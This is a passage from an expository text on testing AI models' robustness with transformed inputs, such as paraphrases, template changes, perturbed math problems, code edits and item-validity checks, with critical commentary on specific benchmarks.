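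The grid itself seems to help testers. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Those without guidance found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those with the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had the template tools found 6.2. These averages are rough because each group had only six people, but most of the gain came from the list, which is free to copy.

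### From TextFlint to FLUKE

TextFlint, a 2021 toolkit by Gui and colleagues, has 20 general-purpose text transformations and 60 for particular tasks. They applied these to 24 datasets and tested 95 models and systems on the transformed data, running more than 67,000 evaluations. On some tasks, BERT's accuracy fell by more than 50%.

The toolkit scores each transformed text automatically, for instance by how many words have changed and how predictable the text is to GPT-2, an older language model. Three native speakers also rated about 50,000 original and transformed texts for grammar and plausibility on a scale from 1 to 5. The originals scored only about 3.7 for grammar on several tasks, so a transformed text that scores 3.6 is almost as grammatical as the originals. These ratings don't measure whether the label is still correct. "John doesn't live in Ireland" is grammatical and plausible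 even if adding the negation has changed the correct answer.

FLUKE does check the labels. Its 17 kinds of change run from spelling, capitals and punctuation through word formation, sentence structure, meaning and the links between sentences to casual style and Singlish. Others introduce old-fashioned words, names and customs from regions that are probably rare in training data, or a different length. Otmakhova and colleagues made about 100 items for each kind of change and task, as follows:

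1. Draw source items at random from the test part of an existing dataset.
2. Ask the language model GPT-4o for one specific change, with worked examples in the prompt.
3. Discard items in which more characters changed than expected.
4. Ask people whether the change is the intended one and the text still reads well. This step kept 93% of the casual rewrites, but only 50% of the items in which a plain word had to give way to one with a prefix or suffix.
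5. Have people label the remaining items without seeing the original labels, and reject those with no clear answer.

For two tasks in which models write free text, the researchers skipped step 4, used only the more reliable kinds of change and did the labelling themselves. They rejected a question about how many blue birds sat in some trees because the edit had changed the three blue birds in the last tree to "sprat birds", and there was no way to tell whether those were blue. They also rejected an edit that changed the instruction "no capital letters" to "no capital letters or punctuation", because the new instruction was harder to follow.

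They tested three small models and five large ones, of which GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, both from 2025, are the most recent. Their measure compares each transformed item with its source item and counts every change between right and wrong, in either direction. If ten answers in 100 get worse and ten get better, accuracy stays the same and the score is 20. These are the scores for GPT-5, in percent:

| Change | Finding names in a text | Resolving pronouns | Following instructions | School arithmetic |
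|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling error | 7.3 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Active to passive | 8.3 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Casual style | 7.4 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Singlish | 7.0 | 2.9 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| Names and customs from other regions | 22.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Negation | 10.5 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 7.0 |

With about 100 items per cell, a score of 10 has a standard error of about three points, so the smaller differences mean little. The larger differences show that the effect of a transformation depends heavily on the task. New names mainly affected the task of finding names. Across the models, most of those changes were improvements, because the unfamiliar names were easier to spot. A test that measured only accuracy could have missed these changes or treated them as a good result.

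Otmakhova and colleagues also report that models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were sometimes less robust than ordinary ones. In finding names, DeepSeek R1 averaged 13.0 and Llama 3.1 only 6.4. But the researchers ran the reasoning models at a temperature of 1, which lets answers vary at random, and the other large models at 0, which almost removes the variation. Some of DeepSeek R1's answers might therefore have changed without any edit. Running the source items twice would show how many, and a tester should do this with any model whose answers vary.

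They also conclude that fluent rewrites do more damage than corrupted text. Their results show this on average, but their spelling function changes a letter or two, while the casual and Singlish versions can replace half the sentence. Determining which kind of change is worse would require matching the amount of change first, and there is no obvious unit for measuring it.

### Transformations that change the answer

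Most of the rules so far keep the answer the same, but Harel-Canada and colleagues study transformations that change it in a known way, which they call *sibylvariant*. The simplest kind moves an item to another class. For example, swapping the verb for its opposite turns "I love pizza" into "I hate pizza" and changes the label from positive to negative. The choice of word matters, because "I love sad films" and "I love happy films" are equally positive. Gui and colleagues have a more precise version for reviews that mention several things. If the task is to judge the opinion of the burgers in "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", then "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" reverses the answer and "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries" keeps it. A model that averages the sentiment of the whole sentence will do poorly on both.

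Harel-Canada and colleagues also mix pairs of texts. TextMix joins two texts end to end, SentMix joins them and shuffles the sentences, and WordMix joins them and shuffles all the words. The new label weights each text's class in proportion to the text's length. If 30 words on surfing precede 70 on machine learning, the label is 0.3 surfing and 0.7 machine learning, and a model that ranks machine learning first and business second scores 0.7.

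Harel-Canada and colleagues compared answer-preserving and answer-changing tests on BERT models trained on ordinary data, using 480,000 test items from six datasets. The answer-changing tests produced the most errors on five of the six. These errors may not all be defects. Length is a crude guide to meaning, as they admit. For example, a review with nine sentences of plot summary followed by "Avoid this film" is negative. WordMix also shuffles the words of two articles together, which is not an input anyone sends to a system in practice.

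Training on such mixtures improved accuracy on the original test items, which suggests to the researchers that the mixtures are close enough to real text. This is weak evidence, since unnatural examples can also help a model learn. The single-word swaps are much more useful than the mixtures for estimating operational robustness, because people do write both "I love pizza" and "I hate pizza".

### Paraphrases by a language model

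Synonym lists and templates can't reword a whole question naturally, so testers now mostly use a language model. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions. The main requirements in their prompt are to keep the meaning, avoid negations, keep questions as questions, and complete sentence fragments naturally.

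The last requirement is risky for HellaSwag, one of the six datasets, whose items consist of the beginning of a scene and four possible continuations. If the paraphrasing model completes the beginning, it may add a continuation that fits none of the four or reveals the correct one. The ban on negations prevents accidental reversals of meaning, but makes "Which of these is not a mammal?" awkward to reword. Using a single prompt for all datasets saves work, but the tester should read some of the paraphrases from each dataset.

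Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models and found that scores declined significantly while the ranking stayed relatively stable. This stability is only partly reassuring, because the models' average scores ranged from 24%, about what guessing among four options would give, to 87%, and scores that far apart can shift a lot without changing the order much. A buyer would mostly be choosing among the top five models, which scored within four points of each other.

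The decline may have occurred because the models depend on the wording, because the paraphrases lost some of the meaning, or because the models had memorised the original questions in training, since all six datasets had been public for years. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) uses rewording to look for such memorisation. It found that two models with about seven billion parameters lost accuracy on reworded science questions, even after a step that removed formatting faults from the paraphrases. Comparing a model's answers across paraphrases helps to separate these explanations. If the answers vary from one good paraphrase to the next, the model depends on wording. If it answers all five paraphrases alike and only the original differently, memorisation or a meaning lost in paraphrasing is more likely.

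A language model also writes in its own style. When asked to reword a customer's hasty message, it tends to produce a tidy sentence and may correct the typing errors. Five such paraphrases can resemble each other more than any of them resembles what customers write. The test then measures robustness to one model's prose, which related models may handle unusually well. Lunardi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write paraphrases and also included it among the 34 models they tested.

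Otmakhova and colleagues checked for a similar problem, because GPT-4o both wrote the changes in their test and was tested on them. They found no significant correlation between how well it wrote a kind of change and how robustly it handled that kind. This doesn't show whether GPT-4o handles its own wording better than somebody else's, which would require a second model or a person to write the same changes. To get more variety, the researchers split each kind of change into subtypes and inserted randomly chosen regions or invented words into the prompts. Including real customer messages as examples in the prompt should also help.

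In *RoParQ* (2025), a benchmark of reworded questions on general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics, larger models were usually more consistent across paraphrases, although gaps remained. Rewording had little effect in *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for finding and exploiting security weaknesses, where one paraphrase of each prompt changed the scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max by an average of 0.032 and left the main conclusions intact. However, a single careful paraphrase is a mild test, and an average can hide larger changes on individual measures.

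### Instructions and layout around the question

A model usually receives a question inside a *prompt template*, which adds instructions and fixes the layout. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes early work by Sclar and colleagues in which small formatting changes shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the typical spread was much smaller, with a median of 6.4 points over 53 tasks.

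Newer models are still sensitive to templates. *CaLLM* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 scored 0.21 on one group of eight tasks in its own chat format and 0.31 in the format of another model, Alpaca. On a second group of 19 tasks, the averages were almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.34, because gains on classification offset losses on free writing. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) gave seven models trivial questions, such as whether "North" is one of North, South, West and East. Accuracy was high overall, but with every template in one plain-language group, at least one model made a mistake.

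One proposed explanation concerns the model's internal representation $h$ of the prompt. For two prompts that differ by $\Delta h$, the change in the log-probability $\log \pi$ of an answer is, to a first approximation, at most

$$\lVert \nabla_h \log \pi \rVert \; \lVert \Delta h \rVert.$$

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) measured both factors through the layers of several models. The gradient shrinks in later layers, but the distance between the two representations grows, so the product never gets close to zero. This allows equivalent prompts to get different answers but doesn't prove that they do, because the product is only an upper limit and the actual change can be far smaller.

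Testers can't avoid the problem by finding a single best template. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that the same template worked best across models on only about 30% of datasets. A comparison that uses one template therefore favours the models that happen to suit it. A company that has already fixed its template should keep it in the test and vary only the part that its customers write.

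Some template changes do more than reword the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tests a paraphrase and a reordered instruction, but also a prompt with three worked examples and one that tells the model to think step by step. Examples add information, and reasoning steps give the model more chances to work out the answer. If accuracy rises with either of these prompts, the added help may be the reason.

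## Writing transformations for mathematics problems and program code

Transformed mathematics problems and programs need less human checking than transformed ordinary text. When somebody rewords a complaint to an airline, a person often has to read the new version to tell whether the old label still fits. But if a tester changes the numbers in an arithmetic problem, a formula gives the new answer, and if a tester edits a program, a computer can run both versions and compare their outputs. The label rule is then a piece of code, which can label thousands of items and also makes it easy to use transformations that change the answer. Such transformations are awkward to use in ordinary text.

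### A word problem as a template

Suppose a phone booth charges 60 cents a minute for the first 10 minutes of a call and 50 cents a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 60 + 50 × 50 = 3,100 cents, or 31 dollars. A tester can turn this problem into a *template* in four steps:

1. Replace the values with variables. The call costs $p$ cents a minute for the first $m$ minutes and $q$ cents a minute after that, and it lasts $n$ minutes.
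2. Give each variable a range close to the original value, so that the arithmetic doesn't become much harder.
3. Write down the constraints. The text says that the price drops, so $q < p$. The call has to reach the cheaper rate, so $n > m$. If the answer should be in whole dollars, the total in cents must be divisible by 100.
4. Write the answer formula, which here is

$$\text{cost in dollars} = \frac{pm + q(n-m)}{100}.$$

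A program then draws random values and discards those that violate a constraint. For example, $p = 80$, $m = 15$, $q = 50$ and $n = 75$ give 1,200 + 3,000 = 4,200 cents, so the new answer is 42 dollars.

A missing constraint produces wrong labels without any warning. Suppose a phone call costs $p$ cents per minute for the first $m$ minutes and $q$ cents per minute after that, so a call of $n$ minutes costs $pm + q(n - m)$ cents when $n > m$. If the tester forgets to require $n > m$, the program could draw a 15-minute call with $p = 70$, $q = 40$ and $m = 20$. The formula gives 1,400 − 200 = 1,200 cents, a plausible 12 dollars, but the caller never reaches the cheaper rate and pays 10.50 dollars.

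The phone booth example comes from *GSM-Symbolic*, in which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built 100 templates from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems. They checked automatically that no original value remained in a template, and that the original values met the constraints and gave the original answer. These checks wouldn't catch the missing constraint above, because the original call is longer than 10 minutes. They also read ten random versions of each problem and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. An easy extra check would be to write a second program that adds up the call's cost minute by minute and compares the total with the formula's answer.

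### The results of GSM-Symbolic

Each template produced 50 versions, which gave 50 test sets of 100 questions each. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
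| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names alone made less difference than new numbers. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst of the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart, and Mirzadeh and colleagues take such variation as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. The variation does show that the model's success on a question depends on the numbers, since otherwise every set would get the same score. But the spread is not large. The scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, compared with the 4.1 expected if each answer were decided by chance with a 79% probability of success.

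The drop from the original questions is also less certain than it looks. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested its significance as if the score on the original 100 questions were exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that this score has sampling error too, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant if that error is counted. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was on the high side of the distribution, but these results are not independent because all the models answered the same 100 questions. If the original numbers happened to be slightly easier, nearly every model would do better on them.

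Added clauses make the problem longer. In the phone example, one new clause lowers the price again to 30 cents after 25 minutes, and another takes 25% off any bill above 10 dollars, so the 60-minute call costs 18 dollars. A model may fail here because the longer problem is too hard for it. This column therefore measures how accuracy falls with difficulty rather than robustness to wording.

The irrelevant clauses don't change the correct answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The added detail is that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small. He has 190 kiwis in total, but o1-mini subtracted the small ones and answered 185. Including eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question in the prompt generally didn't restore the lost accuracy.

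Some of these clauses are more misleading than others. One question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Donating them doesn't change the price difference, which is 60 dollars, but a reader might reasonably suspect that the condition is there for a reason. Giving the same questions to people would show how much of the drop comes from the wording.

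### Edits that require a different method

A template keeps the solution method and changes the numbers, so a model that has learned the method can apply it without checking that it fits. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also tests cases where the method doesn't fit. Twelve doctoral students made a *simple* and a *hard* edit to each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American school competitions. The simple edit leaves the original method usable, while the hard edit changes the text about as little but makes that method fail. Both edits change the answer, so repeating the original answer is always wrong.

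One original problem seats ten people at a round table and chooses three at random to give a presentation. What is the probability that they sit next to each other? There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 groups of neighbours, which gives 1/12. The hard edit has the three present in a particular order, and asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. Now the second presenter must sit in the middle:

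1. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose three people in order.
2. The second presenter can be any of the ten, and the two neighbours can present in either order, which makes 20 successful choices.
3. The probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

A short program can list all 720 choices and confirm this. Huang and colleagues didn't let the models run code, since such brute force would have solved many of the problems. A second annotator checked each answer, and the team reviewed every problem on which o1-mini's answer differed from the answer key.

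Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the edited seating problem in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the 10 failures, it reduced the question to the original one and answered 1/12. The next table gives overall accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
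| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Scores may drop after hard edits because the models apply an old method where it no longer works, or just because the new problems are harder, as the annotators intended. To separate these causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. With only 20 answers per model, each share has a standard error of about ten points, so the true shares could easily be equal. Still, most of the errors apparently had other causes, so reporting o1-mini's whole 16-point drop as a lack of robustness would exaggerate the problem. Comparing the hard edits with unfamiliar problems that need the same new method would separate the two causes more clearly.

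### Scores of newer reasoning models

The strongest models of 2025 and 2026 do much better on some of these tests, but not all. *RIDE* (2025) describes harder rewrites of two sets of competition problems. GPT-5 fell from 93.3% to 86.7% on one set, a difference of two answers if the set has 30 problems, and stayed at 100% on the other. The procedure may favour GPT-5, because the researchers used that model to filter out unsolvable problems and wrong answers. If GPT-5 rejected a good problem because it couldn't solve it, the test lost a problem that GPT-5 would have failed. People with at least a bachelor's degree checked the remaining problems but couldn't restore the missing ones.

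*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 changes to the text structure of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two much smaller models with public weights, Nemotron-7B and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, did well on the original problems, but their scores fell by 53% and 47%. Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell by 52%, so the proprietary models were not all more robust than the open ones.

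An average drop in accuracy doesn't show whether a model failed at the mathematics or at recovering the problem from the rearranged text. Asking the model only to restore the original wording would help distinguish the two. If it can restore the wording and solve the original problem, the failure comes from having to do both at once.

*GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) applied several kinds of change to arithmetic problems in Bangla. GPT-OSS-120B scored 89.8% and Llama 4 Scout 87.4% on rewordings that tested understanding of the problem. The hardest kind of change was "critical thinking", on which scores ranged from 6.6% for Qwen3-32B to 31.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. In the English GSM-Plus, this change removes a fact needed for the answer, so the right response is to point out the gap. The models could do the arithmetic but usually didn't notice that the problem couldn't be solved.

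### Changing the program

In programming tests, the tester can change either the code that a model receives or the description of the code it has to write. Code edits include renaming a variable and rewriting a loop. If the model has to predict the program's output or find a bug, an edit that preserves the program's behaviour should leave the answer unchanged, though the bug's line number may change.

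Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026), in *SCRBench*, apply up to five edits in a row to 418 short Python programs, each with its own tests. They use nine edits. Five should preserve behaviour:

- renaming the most frequent variable
- inserting an unused assignment
- inserting a block that never runs
- turning `a > b` into `b < a`
- rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop

The other four should change behaviour, by swapping arithmetic operators, swapping "and" with "or", reversing comparisons, or flipping a true-or-false value.

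They don't rely on an edit doing what its name suggests. A sequence can use each edit once and may contain at most one that should change behaviour. After every edit, the generator does the following:

1. It checks that the program's syntax tree, a representation of its grammatical structure, has changed. Swapping plus and minus in a program without arithmetic does nothing, so that edit doesn't count.
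2. It runs the tests and rejects the edit if they take longer than 30 seconds. Turning a loop's "add one" into "subtract one" can make it run forever.
3. If all the edits so far should preserve behaviour, it requires the program to pass every test. If one of them should change behaviour, it requires at least one test to fail.

This produced 67,658 pairs of an original and an edited program. A failed test proves that the two programs differ, but as Saghatchian and colleagues acknowledge, passing every test doesn't prove that they behave alike. The tests cover only some inputs, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

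Two of the edits can change a program's behavior without causing its tests to fail. The renaming edit can rename a function's parameter, say from `nums1` to `VAR_0`. Tests that pass the values by position still work, but other code that calls the function with `nums1=` causes an error. The loop edit changes the counter's final value. After `for i in range(3)`, `i` is 2, but after the rewritten loop it is 3. If a later line uses `i` and no test depends on that line, the edited program still passes.

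The acceptance rule can also miss errors once a sequence includes an edit that changes behaviour. After that edit, the program only has to keep failing at least one test, so a later edit that should preserve behaviour could break something else unnoticed. Comparing the program's outputs on the same inputs just before and after each edit would catch most of these errors.

Saghatchian and colleagues tested five models on three tasks: determining whether two programs behave the same, identifying the edit that changed the behaviour, and listing all the edits in order. These are the accuracies in percent.

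| Model | Same behaviour? | Which edit changed it? | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7 | 93.5 | 26.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2 | 97.1 | 39.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 94.7 | 54.4 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.9 | 22.7 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 55.5 | 61.1 | 20.0 |

More edits made it harder for weak models to judge whether two programs behave the same. Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 78.6% after one edit to 60.7% after five, while Qwen3's stayed above 99%. GPT-4.1 nano called almost every pair different, so it got 99% of the different pairs right but only 12% of the equivalent ones.

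Saghatchian and colleagues conclude from the last column that even strong models struggle to track changes. No model got more than 1.1% of the five-edit sequences right. But for some of these items, a model has no way to work out the answer. In one of their examples, a comparison swap comes either just before or just after the insertion of a block that never runs. The two orders produce programs that differ only in the name of the block's unused variable, `cursor_scale` or `token_depth`. The generator picks that name by a calculation that the prompt doesn't explain, so the model has to guess the order, and the benchmark counts a wrong guess as an error. It would be fairer to accept every order that gives the same program apart from invented names.

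### Changing the task description

A programming task's original tests can still be used to check a model's program after the task description is reworded, but only if the new description specifies everything the tests check. For example, if the tests call a function named `count_vowels` and the rewording drops that name, a correct function named `vowel_count` will fail.

According to Saghatchian and colleagues, ReCode, a 2023 benchmark based on two collections of Python tasks, alters both the descriptions inside programs and the code's function names, syntax and formatting. Other researchers extended it to several programming languages in 2025. The same reworded English description can be used for every language, but changes to the code often can't. For example, Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a loop, so a change in indentation that is harmless in Java can break a Python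 program.

Real users also leave things out or contradict themselves. Another 2025 study tested code models on ambiguous, contradictory and incomplete descriptions. For example, the original task might be "Return the average of a list of numbers, rounded to two decimal places."

| Change | New description | Problem with the old tests |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | "Return the average of a list of numbers." | They reject an unrounded answer, although nobody asked for rounding |
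| Ambiguous | "Return the typical value of a list of numbers, rounded to two decimal places." | They reject the median, which is a reasonable reading |
| Contradictory | "Return the average as a whole number, rounded to two decimal places." | No program can satisfy both requirements |

For items with more than one reasonable reading, the tester should decide in advance what counts as correct, such as a program that fits any of those readings or a clarifying question to the user. The original tests measure how often the model guesses what the author wanted. That may be worth knowing, but failing them doesn't show that the model wrote a bad program.

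A third study from that year rewrote the issues in SWE-bench as the short requests that developers type to a coding assistant. These issues are real bug reports from software projects, and they often include an error message and steps to reproduce the fault. A developer might type only "date parsing crashes on leap years, fix it". Shortening a report this way is a corruption function, but the assistant also has the project's code and can try to reproduce the crash, so it may recover what the request left out. Before attributing a failure to the model, the tester should check that the request and the code together still determine the fix.

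### The smallest rewording that changes the program

Most of these tests apply a fixed change and count the correct answers. *Scenario domain analysis*, the method with which Paul and colleagues ranked four language models, instead looks for the smallest rewording that changes the program. Let $t$ be the original description, $D$ the set of its valid rewordings, and $d(x,t)$ the distance between a rewording $x$ and $t$. The model *fails* on $x$ if its program for $x$ behaves differently from its program for $t$. The *minimal distance to failure* is

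$$\Delta(t) = \min\{\, d(x,t) \mid x \in D \text{ and the model fails on } x \,\}.$$

The *maximal safe distance* $\nabla(t)$ is the distance of the farthest rewording that causes no failure and has no closer rewording that causes one. A model's robustness is the average of $\Delta(t)$, or of $\nabla(t)$, over all tasks. A model that writes the same wrong program for every rewording therefore counts as perfectly robust.

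The algorithm handles each task as follows:

1. For each word in the description, find the $n$ words closest to it in GloVe, which represents words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together.
2. Generate rewordings by replacing up to $k$ words with these neighbours. In the experiments, $n$ and $k$ both started at 5.
3. Compute each rewording's distance from the original and sort them from nearest to farthest.
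4. Have the model write a program for the original description, then for each rewording in turn. Generate test inputs from both programs and run both on all of them.
5. Stop at the first difference. Record the distance of that rewording, the *first failure*, and of the one before it, the *last success*.
6. If every rewording passes, increase $n$ and $k$ and continue with the new rewordings only.

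Paul and colleagues prove five theorems about this procedure:

- No rewording lies strictly between the maximal safe distance and the minimal distance to failure.
- Adding valid rewordings can only bring the first failure closer or leave it where it is. The last success can only move outwards, provided it wasn't already beyond the true safe distance.
- If the whole first set passes, the first failure among the added rewordings is at the same distance as the first failure in the enlarged set. This justifies step 6.
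- If the set contains every valid rewording up to the first failure, the distance of the first failure is exactly $\Delta(t)$.
- Under the same condition, the last success gives $\nabla(t)$ or the closest available value below it.

The fourth theorem has a short proof. The set contains every closer rewording, and the model has passed them all, so no failure can be closer.

The condition is hard to meet, because replacing single words misses most of the ways people would phrase a task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model passes rewordings at distances 0.10 and 0.20 and fails at 0.25. If the generator missed a rewording at 0.15 on which the model would also fail, the true minimal distance is at most 0.15, outside the measured range of 0.20 to 0.25. Paul and colleagues take the gap between the last success and the first failure, about 5% on average, as a limit on the error. But this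 gap only measures how closely spaced the generated rewordings are and does not account for the missing ones.

The rewordings may also be invalid. For the task of replacing a specified character in a text with another character, one sample uses "a specified protagonist" because GloVe places "protagonist" near "character". Another begins "Notes a Java program". If the model correctly writes a different program for such a description, the algorithm still records a failure. Invalid rewordings therefore make a model look less robust than it is, while missing rewordings make it look more robust.

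Paul and colleagues ran the method on 900 Java tasks with Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 13B and Falcon 7B. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about current models. The table gives the average first failure under three of the ten distance measures.

| Measure | Gemini Pro | Codex | Llama 2 | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning, scored by RoBERTa (lower is more robust) | 1.037 | 1.088 | 1.195 | 1.205 |
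| Euclidean distance between text representations (higher is more robust) | 0.531 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 0.407 |
| BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases (lower is more robust) | 0.427 | 0.416 | 0.534 | 0.530 |

Gemini Pro came first on nine of the ten measures, and Codex came first on BLEU. Llama 2 and Falcon were close on every measure, and which one ranked higher depended on the measure. With Euclidean distance, the correlation between task complexity and robustness was about −0.98 for every model. However, this correlation is based on averages for only six levels of complexity, so it doesn't reflect the variation between tasks.

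Paul and colleagues recommend the RoBERTa score because it gave every rewording of a task a different distance, while counting changed words produced many ties. Avoiding ties helps with sorting, but random numbers would avoid them too. It would be more useful to know whether the rewordings with the smallest distances are the ones people judge closest in meaning.

They summarise the results by saying that a model starts to write incorrect programs when someone replaces two or three words with near neighbours. This makes the models sound more fragile than they were. The algorithm queried the model about 14 times per task, so roughly a dozen rewordings passed before one failed. The result describes the nearest failure the search found, but a developer who rewords a task once wants to know how often an ordinary rewording fails. A tester would estimate that by drawing rewordings at random and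 counting the failures.

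## Checking that the transformed items are valid

A transformation function can run without an error and still make some items invalid. Added fog may completely hide a sign in an image, and a paraphrase may change a question's meaning. The tester needs to check three things about each item, because an item can fail one check and pass the other two.

| Question | A road-sign item that fails | Effect on the test |
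|---|---|---|
| Does the item belong to the task? | Fog so dense that the picture is plain grey | The classifier can only guess |
| Is the assigned answer right? | An image editor turned a 60 limit into an 80, and the label still reads 60 | A correct reading counts as an error |
| Could the item occur in the scenario? | Thick fog inside a tunnel | The error is real, but drivers would hardly ever meet it |

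A valid item, as defined earlier, belongs to the task and has the right answer, but it needn't look real. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that a digitally altered picture of a dog can look very odd and still plainly show a dog. They use "valid" more loosely, for any picture that a person can confidently give some label from the task. A handwritten 5 that has turned into a clear 6 is valid in their sense, so they count preserved labels separately. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), reviewers judge whether the label still fits, with "Unsure" as an option, and rate realism on a separate scale.

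### Automatic rules and similarity thresholds

The easiest checks are rules that a program applies to every item. The program can reject a copy identical to its source, an empty question or a picture of a single colour. For arithmetic and code, it can also do much of the checking by running a formula or the tests, but prose has no such check.

A grammar checker helps a little, but it doesn't detect changes of meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which swap words for synonyms until a classifier gives the wrong answer. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "we wanting". But TextFooler also turned a film review's "riveting and surprisingly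 romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which is grammatical but no longer praises the film.

A *similarity threshold* catches some of these. A neural network represents each text as a list of numbers, and the program rejects an item if its list differs too much from the source's. To find a sensible threshold, Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70. The researchers then raised TextFooler's minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and added the grammar checker. The average rating rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset.

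Much of the models' apparent fragility therefore came from texts that no longer meant the same thing. The fall in the success rate doesn't measure how many texts were invalid, though, because a strict threshold also rejects good rewordings. Nearly all of the effect came from the similarity thresholds. On one set of film reviews, removing the word-similarity threshold raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

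Similarity scores also miss small edits that matter, such as changing "now" to "not" or blurring one digit on a distant sign.

### Learned validators

A *learned validator* is a model that decides whether an item looks like legitimate input. Riccio and Tonella tested two for images, DAIV and SelfOracle, which work in much the same way:

1. Train a network on the classifier's own training images to compress each one into a short list of numbers and rebuild it.
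2. Have the network rebuild each new image, and measure how much the result differs from the image.
3. Reject the image if the difference exceeds a threshold. SelfOracle sets the threshold from the errors on the training images, while DAIV also uses images that don't belong to the task.

The study applied the validators to images from five test generators, using only images that a classifier had misclassified. Each generator produced 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, always starting from an image of a 5, and four of them also produced 20 pictures of pizza. Two people judged each image, and 220 people took part in total.

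Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time and call this a good match. But by their detailed counts, a program that accepted everything would have done at least as well as either validator on all three datasets. Among the handwritten digits, SelfOracle rejected 60 images, all of which people recognised as digits, and accepted all 19 that people rejected. The 60 came from a generator that alters the background, which is pure black in the training images. Both validators accepted every picture of pizza, including six that people rejected.

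The validators measure how far an image is from the training data, but a robustness test is supposed to contain images that are far from it. A validator trained on clear photographs may well reject an image simply because it is foggy.

Automatic validators also ignore the label. Among the house-number images from the generator Sinvad that people agreed on, 90% contained a recognisable digit, but only 9% of those digits were still a 5. The average across the five generators was 38%. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) left out automatic validators for this reason and recruited 364 people instead.

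Comparing each transformed image with its source is more promising. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines several such comparisons with *active learning*, in which a program selects the most informative items for a person to label. This method reached an average accuracy of 97%, at least 12.9% better than two earlier validators that needed the same manual effort. Before relying on such a tool, a tester should find out what share of the invalid items it catches, because if 97% of the items are valid, accepting all of them is also 97% accurate.

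### What people catch and what they miss

Reviewers are most useful for checking paraphrases, because language models write well even when they change the meaning. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark for analysing scientific data, uses a language model to make stiff template questions sound natural. Its developers checked 50 paraphrases from each of three models.

| Paraphrasing model | Fluent | Same meaning | Unambiguous |
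|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 78% | 80% |
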